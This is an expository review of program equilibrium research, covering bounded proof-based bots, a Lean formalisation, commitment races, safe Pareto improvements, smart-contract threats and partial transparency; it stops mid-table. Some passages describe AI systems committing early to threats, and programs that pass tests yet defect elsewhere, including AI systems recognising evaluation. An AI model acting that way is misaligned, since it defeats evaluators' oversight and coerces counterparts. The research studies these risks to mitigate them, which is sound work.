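The second proof is the difficult one. A copy of PrudentBot defects against DefectBot only because its proof search fails, and PrudentBot must prove this failure within *k* symbols. The original PrudentBot used a stronger proof system for this check, but according to Duclaux and colleagues, the bounded version's only option is a larger budget.

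The payoffs for large *k*, with PrudentBot's first, are:

| PrudentBot's opponent | If the proof of failure is too long | If it fits within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **CUPOD** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **DUPOC** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **CIMCIC** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the proof of failure is too long, PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues tried, including a copy of itself. A bounded PrudentBot therefore exists, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with DUPOC and with a copy of itself, as the original PrudentBot does with FairBot and its own copy.

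A lender would face the same difficulty if it approved only borrowers who would refuse credit to a known defaulter. It would have to show that a borrower's checks on the defaulter would find nothing favourable, which may be harder than running those checks.

### CUPOD against CIMCIC

The fifth problem on the 2022 list, CUPOD against CIMCIC, depends on two searches. CUPOD never exploits an opponent, which leaves three outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues proved which conditions lead to each when *k* is large:

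| | CUPOD, CIMCIC |
|---|---|
| **CIMCIC proves "if I cooperate, CUPOD cooperates"** | 2, 2 |
| **CIMCIC doesn't, and CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects** | 0, 0 |
| **Neither program finds its proof** | −1, 3 |

From outside the system, the implication that CIMCIC tries to prove is easy to derive if we assume that S is sound. If CIMCIC cooperates, S contains no proof that CIMCIC defects, so CUPOD finds none and cooperates. But for CIMCIC to use this argument, S itself would have to rule out a false proof of up to *k* symbols, which leads back to the bounded consistency problem.

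Critch and colleagues had been unable to choose between these same three outcomes, so the problem is still open. Duclaux and colleagues have shown that proving either of the first two would be at least as hard as answering the bounded consistency problem. If both searches fail, a lenient institution gets −1 against a partner that would have cooperated if it could have verified the effect of cooperating.

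### Checking the proofs by computer

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID example shows. In July 2026, Levine asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to check a collection of open problems, and it found a more serious error, a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded Löb theorem. All the results about copies of DUPOC and CUPOD depend on this theorem. The model also suggested a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis later that month.

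One safeguard is to write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Duclaux and several of the same co-authors presented a first Lean formalisation of proof-based programs at a 2026 workshop. According to Levine, it includes a version of Critch's theorem for a specially designed proof system and an automated way to write proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. Another 2026 Lean library, by A. M. Berns, covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, which search for proofs with no limit on length.

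The November preprint comes with a much larger formalisation, which covers the system S and proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. Software agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable language models wrote most of the code, which contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The work took about two months.

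About 96,000 of those lines establish a limit on how many symbols S needs to prove that a given proof exists. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this number grows only in proportion to the length of that proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, under which the number may grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the length. This is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, because the argument applies the limit only to proofs that are very short compared with *k*. So for S, the theorems that two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect no longer depend on an assumption about efficiency. The proofs still don't show how large *k* has to be.

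The formalisation also covers every pairing of twelve programs, including each program with a copy of itself. It decides 69 of these 78 pairs. The other nine depend on whether a search can succeed within its budget, and the Lean theorems give the outcome in each case. All nine involve either DUPOC or CIMCIC, which miss a chance to cooperate whenever the proof they need is too long.

The kernel checks every proof, so a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote it. But the kernel can't check whether the definitions describe the programs the researchers had in mind. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that a sceptical reader would have to check by hand. They also rely on an existing Lean library for the basic definitions of logic and arithmetic. Anyone who relies on the results should inspect the ten definitions, which is far easier than inspecting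 159,000 lines.

### The ten problems of 2022

Duclaux and colleagues address four of the ten problems that Critch and colleagues posed. The other six appear to be open:

| Problem | Status |
|---|---|
| **1.** Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself | Open |
| **2.** Find when a population containing DUPOCs will come to consist of G-fair programs | Open |
| **3.** DUPOC against CUPOD | Settled for S: DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates |
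| **4.** Run two DUPOCs on an ordinary computer | Open |
| **5.** CUPOD against CIMCIC | Open, but tied to the bounded consistency problem |
| **6.** DUPOC against DIMCID | Settled: both defect |
| **7.** Extend the bounded Löb theorem to a general logic that keeps track of proof lengths | Open |
| **8.** Have the Haskell program for modal agents report the proof lengths they need | Open |
| **9.** Write a PrudentBot with a proof budget | Done, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with its copy |
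| **10.** Write a program for a game with a third action | Open |

The Lean proofs don't solve the fourth problem, because they establish the programs' behavior without running them. Duclaux and colleagues consider the searches too long to carry out in practice. They have also simulated populations that contain DUPOC, but these simulations cover particular sets of programs and don't establish the general conditions sought in the second problem.

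Levine has posed a narrower version of the seventh problem. If a proof of "if P is provable, then P" has *k* symbols, how many symbols does the resulting proof of P need?

The tenth problem adds a third action, "encroach", to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is more tempting than defection and does more harm. Critch and colleagues want a program that cooperates if it can prove that both players will cooperate, defects if it can't prove that but can prove that both will defect, and otherwise encroaches. The program runs the second proof search only if the first fails. To predict that the program will defect, an opponent must therefore prove that the first search fails, and that proof may not fit within the opponent's budget.

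## Threats and incompatible demands, 2019 to 2026

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both designers prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but two parties bargaining over money may agree only that any deal is better than none. Each can then commit to a large demand through a binding rule that the other can read, leaving the other to give way. If both do this, they may end up with less than if neither had been able to commit.

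### Dividing ten coins

Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program that demands a whole number of coins from a pile of ten. If the two demands add up to ten or less, each designer gets what their program demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. A hard bargainer might submit this:

```
DemandBot(opponent's code):  return 7
```

DemandBot is unexploitable in the sense that no opponent can make it settle for less than 7 coins. But two DemandBots demand 14 between them, so both designers get 0.

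DemandBot ignores its opponent's code. A program that reads the code can avoid this clash:

```
YieldBot(opponent's code):
    if opponent's code = DemandBot's code:  return 3
    otherwise:                              return 7
```

The payoffs are:

| | DemandBot | YieldBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DemandBot** | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| **YieldBot** | 3, 7 | 0, 0 |

Ann and Ben now bargain over programs instead of coins, and each wants the other to submit YieldBot. Suppose Ann thinks Ben will submit YieldBot with probability *p*, and DemandBot otherwise. DemandBot brings her 7*p* on average, while a program that always demands 3 brings her 3 for certain. She does best with DemandBot if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. If both designers put the chance at 50%, both submit DemandBot and get nothing, although each chose sensibly given what they believed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers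 in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes the same failure between two assistants trying to schedule a meeting.

More sophisticated programs don't remove the problem. Tennenholtz's method of comparing texts, with a demand for all ten coins as the punishment, makes every division a program equilibrium, including 9–1 and 5–5. The designers choose the programs before the programs read each other, so they can't use that reading to decide which split to write down.

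### The race to commit first

If Ben could read Ann's DemandBot before writing his own program, he would do best to demand 3. Ann therefore gains by committing first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this gives agents a reason to commit as early as possible, even when they know very little.

The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The driver who first throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash.

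"First" here refers to what each agent knows, not to clock time. A commitment influences an agent only if the agent learns of it before making its own. An agent can therefore avoid others' influence by committing before it looks at them. But if both drivers do this, both throw out their steering wheels and crash.

An agent that commits before looking may also commit to something it would have rejected after more thought. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but judge fairness by different standards. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could get.

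These standards can clash. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing ten hours on a machine, and Ben has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives them 5 hours each. Ann could get at most 10 hours and Ben at most 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann twice as much as Ben, or about 6.67 hours to his 3.33. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky share and Ben to the Nash share, they demand about 11.67 hours in total. Each sees the other as a bully, and neither gets any time.

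A delay in verifying commitments can be enough to produce incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may bind their successors before either learns of the other's commitment.

Kokotajlo holds these claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big. One objection is that people seldom ruin each other this way. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can do so by changing its own code, and that reputation may restrain powerful AI systems less than it restrains people. Another objection is that an intelligent agent would see the disaster coming. It would weigh the benefits of learning more, but the race gives it a reason to stop learning sooner than would be best for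 everyone. Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how strong this incentive is, and it would be weak if few others were watching or if ignorance were very harmful.

### Refusing to be bullied

A natural reply is to ignore commitments made to extort a concession. If Ben's program demands 5 coins whatever Ann's program does, and Ann knows this, she gains nothing by committing to 7. The policy deters her only if she learns of it before she submits her program. If she has already submitted DemandBot because she expected Ben to yield, his refusal leaves both with nothing. Refusing to give in is therefore also a commitment, and Ben faces the same race to commit first.

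The policy also needs a test for extortion. Someone who threatens to break a shop's windows would otherwise have no reason to break them. Ann's program only threatens to withhold her agreement, which she is free to do anyway. If Ben treats any demand above 5 as extortion, his policy amounts to a demand for 5, and Ann may sincerely believe she deserves more.

Ben could lose less by giving in some of the time. Suppose his program accepts a demand for 7 with a probability just below 5/7, or about 71%. Ann then averages slightly less than 5 coins when she demands 7, so she does better by asking for half. If she demands 7 anyway, Ben averages about 2.1 coins instead of 0.

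This rule also works fairly well when the two sides honestly disagree. In the machine example, Ben would accept Ann's demand for 6.67 hours just under 75% of the time. But the rule only works if one side is still free to accept, so it doesn't help two programs that have both committed to fixed demands.

Ben's program could instead base its response on how Ann reached her commitment. It might accept a demand she reached by studying the dispute, but reject one she adopted because she expected him to give in. The source code may not contain this information. DemandBot is the same single line whether Ann wrote it to extort coins or because she thought 7 was fair. Ben would need records of how she designed it, and she could get around even those by hiring a designer who sincerely believes she deserves 7.

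A waiting period before commitments become binding would let the two sides notice that their demands clash. But each would want the other to revise its demands, so the contest might move to the end of the waiting period.

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) at first argued that an agent could resist outside influence by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this solution, but still thought it might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster.

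### Making conflict cheaper

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for ways to make a failed negotiation less harmful without changing either side's bargaining position or trying to settle who should win.

In the paper's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army gets a payoff of 5 against a country without one, which gets −5. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each country gets −3. The parliaments trust their commissions but can't predict what they will do.

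The parliaments can agree to give new instructions. The commissions must not raise armies, and may only send the country's leader to demand the desert or refrain from doing so. They must also treat a clash between the two leaders as though it were as bad as a war, with a payoff of −3 each. The commissions now face the same choice as before with the same numbers, so they should decide in the same way. But the real payoffs to the countries have changed:

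| What the commissions decide | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, and both do better in the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*, because it leaves every player at least as well off with certainty. This holds however the commissions would behave, so the parliaments don't need to estimate the chance of war or agree on who should get the desert. If each commission would make the demand a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

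The parliaments must be able to read each other's rules, because each makes its new instructions conditional on the other's giving the same ones. Without this condition, either country could raise an army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5.

The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that is strictly worse than another, and removing such options doesn't change their other choices. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. The second assumption is more plausible for software than for people, who might find it hard to fear a harmless clash between two leaders as much as a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the countries pay their commissions according to the altered payoffs, which would give the members a personal reason to avoid the clash.

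Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under their two assumptions, deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for large games. The problem becomes much easier if the players can invent new options with any payoffs that the original game allows.

Sometimes one player can make the change alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource that one is tempted to steal. The other guards it, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can commit the robot not to steal, but have it choose between projects as if it were still stealing under guard. The other robot then has no reason to keep guarding, and the two settle on projects as they would have before.

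*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces them to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann, who coined the name. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains that an agent protecting something valuable also learns to care just as much about preventing some other act. For example, a shop's agent might care as much about protecting a certain sheet of paper as about protecting the shop's windows. A blackmailer can then threaten to tear up the paper and expect the same response, and if the negotiation fails, the shop loses the paper instead of its windows.

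Making the agent care about the paper doesn't harm the blackmailer, as a policy of never giving in would, so the blackmailer has no reason to resist it. It also doesn't require anyone to judge which side has the stronger position. But the blackmailer must believe that the agent really cares about the paper, and the shop gains nothing if the blackmailer threatens the windows instead.

Later work relaxes what players must be able to see. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on promises that others can check after the game from what happened. One type is "disarmament", a promise not to use certain actions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the reasoning to someone who chooses which game a group of agents will play but can't predict which equilibrium they will reach.

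Making conflict less harmful might also encourage larger demands. In the coin game, Ann demands 7 if she thinks the probability *p* that Ben will yield is above 43%. If a failed deal gave each of them 2 coins instead of 0, demanding 7 would earn her 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 3 whenever *p* is above 20%. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, where insured people take more risks. It suggests that others may agree to an improvement only if taking part gives nobody a reason to demand more, but how to make that condition precise is still an open question.

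### Programs that renegotiate

The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but designers often have beliefs about the programs their own will meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether such designers would choose a safe Pareto improvement or avoid one for fear of weakening their position.

In their scheduling example, Ann and Ben must agree on one of three times to meet:

| | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
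|---|---|---|
| **Slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **No agreement** | 0 | 0 |

If Ann's program insists on slot 1 and Ben's on slot 2, they don't meet. Each designer could wrap the original program in another one that tries to repair such an outcome:

```
RenegotiatingBot(opponent's code):
    if the opponent isn't a renegotiating program:
        act as my original program would
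    work out what our two original programs would do
    if we both propose the same improvement on that outcome:
        play my part of the improvement
    otherwise:
        play my original program's action
```

If both programs propose slot 3 as the remedy for a failed negotiation, both designers get 1 instead of 0. If the proposals differ, the programs do what they would have done without renegotiating. Ann therefore loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, provided Ben's program doesn't treat her worse for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if the designers are certain that this condition holds, each always considers some renegotiating program at least as good as the original.

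The designers still need to propose the same improvement. Ann would prefer slot 1 as the remedy and Ben would prefer slot 2, so the original dispute could reappear. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this risk by having each program submit a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks a shared outcome for which no other shared outcome is better for both players.

A program must be able to adjust its set to the other program's. Suppose Ben's program would have accepted a lottery that gives them slot 1 with probability 0.6 and no meeting otherwise, which is worth 1.8 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben. If Ann's set always included slot 3, the rule might pick slot 3 instead, which is worth only 1 to her, so she wants to add it only when it won't replace something better for her.

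The guarantee depends on the lowest payoff that each player gets in any *efficient* outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without harming the other. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them, so this lowest payoff is 1 for each player. When the original programs fail to agree, Ann can safely add every outcome that gives Ben exactly 1 and herself at least 1. Ben can likewise add every outcome that gives Ann exactly 1 and himself at least 1. The only payoff common to both additions is 1 for each player, which slot 3 provides.

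This addition doesn't weaken Ann's position. It offers Ben no more than he would get from slot 1, her favourite outcome, so it gives him no reason to refuse slot 1. If she also added outcomes worth 2 to Ben, he might refuse slot 1 to get one of those.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a designer never expects to do worse by adding these outcomes, and that if both designers add them, each gets at least the lowest efficient payoff. The designers don't have to agree on a fair division or predict each other correctly, but they must be certain that the other program won't respond to the addition by withdrawing outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. The proof also assumes that designers include extra outcomes when they expect to lose nothing, that everyone knows the payoffs, and that each program can read the other's exact code and recognise it as a renegotiating program.

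The assumption that programs won't punish willingness to renegotiate is the hardest to defend. A designer who wants a reputation for toughness might submit a program that demands more from anyone willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible because adding renegotiation does the other side no harm, but they leave open which conditions might violate their assumptions. They also leave open what happens when one side moves first, since its willingness to renegotiate might reveal private information.

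Even when it holds, the guarantee can be very weak. In the coin game, giving all ten coins to Ben is efficient, because any change that helps Ann would take coins from him. Ann's lowest efficient payoff is therefore 0, and so is Ben's, so two DemandBots that renegotiate in this way aren't guaranteed any coins. The guarantee is useful when even the loser in a one-sided deal would be much better off than in a conflict, as might be the case if the alternative were war.

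More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help much. In the scheduling game, a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each player an average payoff of 2. But if each designer expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both offer only tiny concessions before then. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the players can improve their payoffs in every round and still end up barely above the guaranteed minimum.

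### Threats by smart contract

In a program game, the designers submit their programs at the same time. On a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by a network of computers, people publish smart contracts one after another, so a contract can specify how it will respond to contracts published later. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a cut in the game, which removes some of its owner's future options.

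Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, describe a game in which Ben has a coin and decides whether to give it to Ann. Ann can then do nothing or trigger a disaster that ruins them both. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and each of them would lose 100 in the disaster. Without contracts, Ben keeps the coin because Ann would never carry out a threat to trigger the disaster, so Ann gets 0 and Ben gets 1.

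Now Ann publishes a contract that triggers the disaster automatically if Ben keeps the coin. Ben must choose between losing 100 and losing the coin, so he hands it over. Ann gets 1, Ben gets 0, and the disaster never happens. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a market leader that commits to a strategy before its rival does.

Publishing a contract after Ann's doesn't help Ben, because hers can trigger the disaster unless his commits him to giving up the coin. But if he publishes first, he can commit to keeping the coin whatever her contract contains. Ann's threat would then ruin her and gain her nothing, so she doesn't make it. Whoever publishes first gets the coin, as in Kokotajlo's race. The contracts don't have to analyse each other, because Ann can require Ben to publish one exact text and have her contract check for it as CliqueBot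 would.

An attack of this kind can also turn competitors into allies. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) consider an auction with two identical items and three bidders, where the two highest bidders win and pay what they bid. Suppose an item is worth 6 to the first bidder, 8 to the second and 10 to the third. The second and third normally bid just over 6 to beat the first.

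The third bidder publishes a contract that promises to bid almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding slightly less, and otherwise to bid just over 6 as usual. If they comply, the third bidder wins one item and the other two have an equal chance of winning the other. Ignoring the tiny bids, the results are:

| | Ordinary auction | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **First bidder** | 0 | 3 |
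| **Second bidder** | 2 | 4 |
| **Third bidder** | 4 | 10 |
| **Seller's revenue** | 12 | 0 |

All three bidders gain, so the others comply willingly, and the seller bears the whole loss. The second bidder would refuse if they valued an item at more than 12, because they would then gain more from winning the ordinary auction than from a 50% chance of a free item. With more bidders, the attacker can recruit a few who value the items highly by promising them free items. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the attack also works in theory on the auction that Ethereum, a large blockchain, uses to decide which transactions to process.

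As a defence, they propose designing games that are *Stackelberg resilient*, meaning that the equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can publish contracts, whatever the order. A game that is resilient when several players can publish contracts is also resilient when fewer can. Checking for resilience is practical in two-player games where both players can see every move, but there is probably no efficient method for games in general.

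One escrow contract holds the buyer's money until the sale is complete and requires both sides to pay a deposit. A buyer who falsely reports a missing item loses their deposit. Suppose the item is worth 20 to the buyer, the price is 10 and the deposit is 5. The seller can publish a contract that withholds the item unless the buyer commits to making a false report. The buyer complies because they still gain 5, which is better than no sale, though an honest sale would have gained them 10. The seller earns nothing extra, so only a seller who wants to hurt the buyer would use this attack.

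The other escrow contract sends disputes to an arbitrator who sometimes makes mistakes. A false report might now cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to force one. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this version is resilient whichever side publishes first.

A third player can sometimes protect the victim of a threat by promising to soften its consequences. In a three-player example from the same paper, this works if the protector commits before the attacker. If the protector commits last, the attack succeeds, because by then the protector would have to keep a promise it would rather break.

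Researchers have since found similar attacks in other settings. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes how a vendor who commits first can charge a buyer the full value of an item. Hajjar (2024), in *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, studies how people who supply funds to an automated exchange can gain power over its fees by using a contract to threaten a move to a copy of the exchange. These results come from models rather than observed thefts. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) shows that some participants could do better by publishing a contract than by following the network's rules, but leaves open what happens when all of them can publish one.

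## Agents that see only part of each other, 2013 to 2026

Anyone can read a smart contract, but most institutions show outsiders only part of how they decide. They also know things about themselves that outsiders can't learn from their rules, such as how much they could afford to pay. They can cooperate despite some of this secrecy, depending on what stays hidden.

### Private information

Forges studied players who commit to readable rules but keep some facts private. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, equilibrium payoffs must be feasible and give each player at least the punishment level, given what that player knows. They must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning nobody gains by pretending to have different information.

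This last condition matters because players can't check each other's claims. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that offers its neighbour a share of disputed territory without knowing whether the neighbour's army is strong. If the neighbour refuses, they go to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the neighbour would win 80% of the time with a strong army and 40% with a weak one. A strong neighbour refuses any share below 0.7, while a weak one accepts 0.3. If the first country puts the chance of a strong army below 2/3, its best offer is 0.3, which leads to war if the neighbour is strong. A strong neighbour can't prevent the war by saying that it is strong, because a weak one would say the same.

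The neighbour could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and the first country could then attack that site. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with rules that disclose information conditionally. The neighbour admits inspectors only if the first country has bound itself to make an acceptable offer and leave the weak point alone. If the first country has adopted any other rule, the neighbour discloses nothing and punishes it.

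With such rules, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the punishment level can be equilibrium payoffs, even if they aren't incentive compatible. The result assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure, so a weak neighbour can't show the inspectors a strong army.

### When a change of plan may show

People's faces and behaviour may reveal their intentions, even though people don't publish source code. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) study players who believe that if they change their minds, others might notice.

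Suppose Row intends to cooperate and thinks Column will cooperate with probability *q*. On the payoffs used here, Row expects 3*q* − 1. If Row defects instead, Row thinks Column will notice with probability *r* and defect too. Column then cooperates with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, so Row expects 3(1 − *r*)*q*. Cooperating is at least as good when

3*q* − 1 ≥ 3(1 − *r*)*q*, or *rq* ≥ 1/3.

If Row is certain that Column means to cooperate, a one-in-three chance of being noticed is enough for Row to cooperate too. If Row thinks Column is 60% likely to cooperate, the chance of being noticed must be at least 56%. If Row thinks Column is less than one-third likely to cooperate, Row does better to defect even if Column is sure to notice.

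Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments. They suggest people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, and cite evidence that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous. Critch and colleagues object that results on translucency assume common knowledge of rationality, which may be unrealistic. The objection applies to Capraro and Halpern's equilibrium concept, and in a later version, *Translucent Players* (2016), they concede that the concept relies on strong assumptions. The condition *rq* ≥ 1/3 is less demanding, since it depends only on what Row believes.

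### A single number

Programs can also cooperate when all they learn about each other is how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that receive one number measuring the difference between them. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might know that they come from the same code base.

In the main example, each designer chooses a threshold, and the program cooperates if the reported difference is at most that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and neither reported difference can exceed 1, so both programs always cooperate and each designer gets 2.

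Suppose designer 1 lowers program 1's threshold from 1 to 0.9. Both reports rise by 0.1, so program 1 cooperates 80% of the time and program 2 cooperates 90% of the time. Designer 1 then gets 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, less than the 2 it gets when both thresholds are 1. Program 1 can defect more only by becoming less like program 2, which makes program 2 defect more too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both designers to set a threshold of 1.

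Other equilibria are worse. With both thresholds at 0.5, the programs cooperate only half the time and each designer gets 1. With both at 0, the programs defect. The kind of error also matters. If it follows a bell curve, and cooperation brings the other player 2 instead of 3, neither program cooperates more than half the time in any equilibrium.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, one number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency. But the measure in their proof shows only whether each designer submitted the expected program, which is the same check CliqueBot makes, carried out by someone else. More natural measures support fewer outcomes, which can be an advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, under a few conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff,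 which excludes lopsided arrangements like the one between two UnequalBots.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a player who considers switching strategies takes this as evidence that similar players would switch too. If the players are not similar at all, the equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. Exact copies must choose the strategy that is best for all of them when they all choose it, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is cooperation. This revives Rapoport's argument, which Howard started with, and is open to the same reply, because one player's choice has no effect on the other's. In the threshold game, by contrast, lowering a threshold causes the other program to defect more often.

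### Transparency maps

A similarity score is one of many things a program might learn about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues describe them all with *transparency maps*. For each program the opponent might submit, a transparency map specifies the belief that the player's own program receives. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program the opponent could have submitted.

If player 2 submits program *q*, player 1's program *p* receives the belief τ₁(*q*) instead of the text of *q*. Likewise, *q* receives τ₂(*p*). Player 1's payoff is therefore

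U₁(*p*, *q*) = u₁(*p*(τ₁(*q*)), *q*(τ₂(*p*))).

If the map always gives probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted, the result is the ordinary program game. If it gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the programs learn nothing about each other, and each designer in effect picks an action. Between these extremes, a program might learn only that its opponent is probably a DUPOC.

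Duclaux and colleagues let a third party choose the map. A regulator, for example, might decide how much two firms must reveal to each other.

### Changes that the other side can't see

Transparency helps only if it reveals something about how a player will act. Duclaux and colleagues say that player 1 has *undetectable deviations* if player 1 can always change what their program does without changing the belief that player 2's program receives. More exactly, for any program *p* that player 1 might submit, any belief *p* might receive, and any action, there must be another program that takes that action when it receives that belief and gives player 2's program the same belief as *p* does.

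If both players have undetectable deviations, only the base game's pure equilibrium outcomes remain. To see why, suppose *p* and *q* form an equilibrium in which *p* plays action *a* and *q* plays action *b*.

1. Let *x* be player 1's best action against *b* in the base game.
2. By assumption, there is a program *r* that looks just like *p* to player 2's program and plays *x* on the belief that *p* received.
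3. If player 1 submits *r* instead of *p*, *q* receives the same belief as before and still plays *b*. Player 1 now gets u₁(*x*, *b*).
4. Since *p* and *q* are an equilibrium, this can't be more than u₁(*a*, *b*). So *a* is also a best action against *b*.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so *a* and *b* are a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Testing a program without reading its code may still allow such deviations. If player 2 sees only how player 1's program acts on certain test inputs, player 1 can submit a program that passes every test and defects on other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction. They raise the same concern about AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

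Full transparency rules out undetectable deviations, because no two programs look the same. Player 1 has undetectable deviations only if every group of programs that look alike to player 2 contains at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, this is impossible if player 2 can distinguish more than four groups.

### Eight programs in full view

The theorem doesn't say how much transparency cooperation needs. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight programs and the same payoff table as the one used here. Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run their opponent against simple programs:

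- **TitForTatBot** runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- **DBot** runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- **OBot** cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or, failing that, with CopyBot.

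With full transparency and large proof budgets, the row program's designer gets:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
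| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

DUPOC's matches with DBot and EBot depend on the bounded consistency problem. The table follows the convention that DUPOC doesn't find the proof it needs.

If designers may also choose among programs at random, the equilibria form three groups:

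| | Example, with both designers doing the same | Chance that both programs cooperate | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
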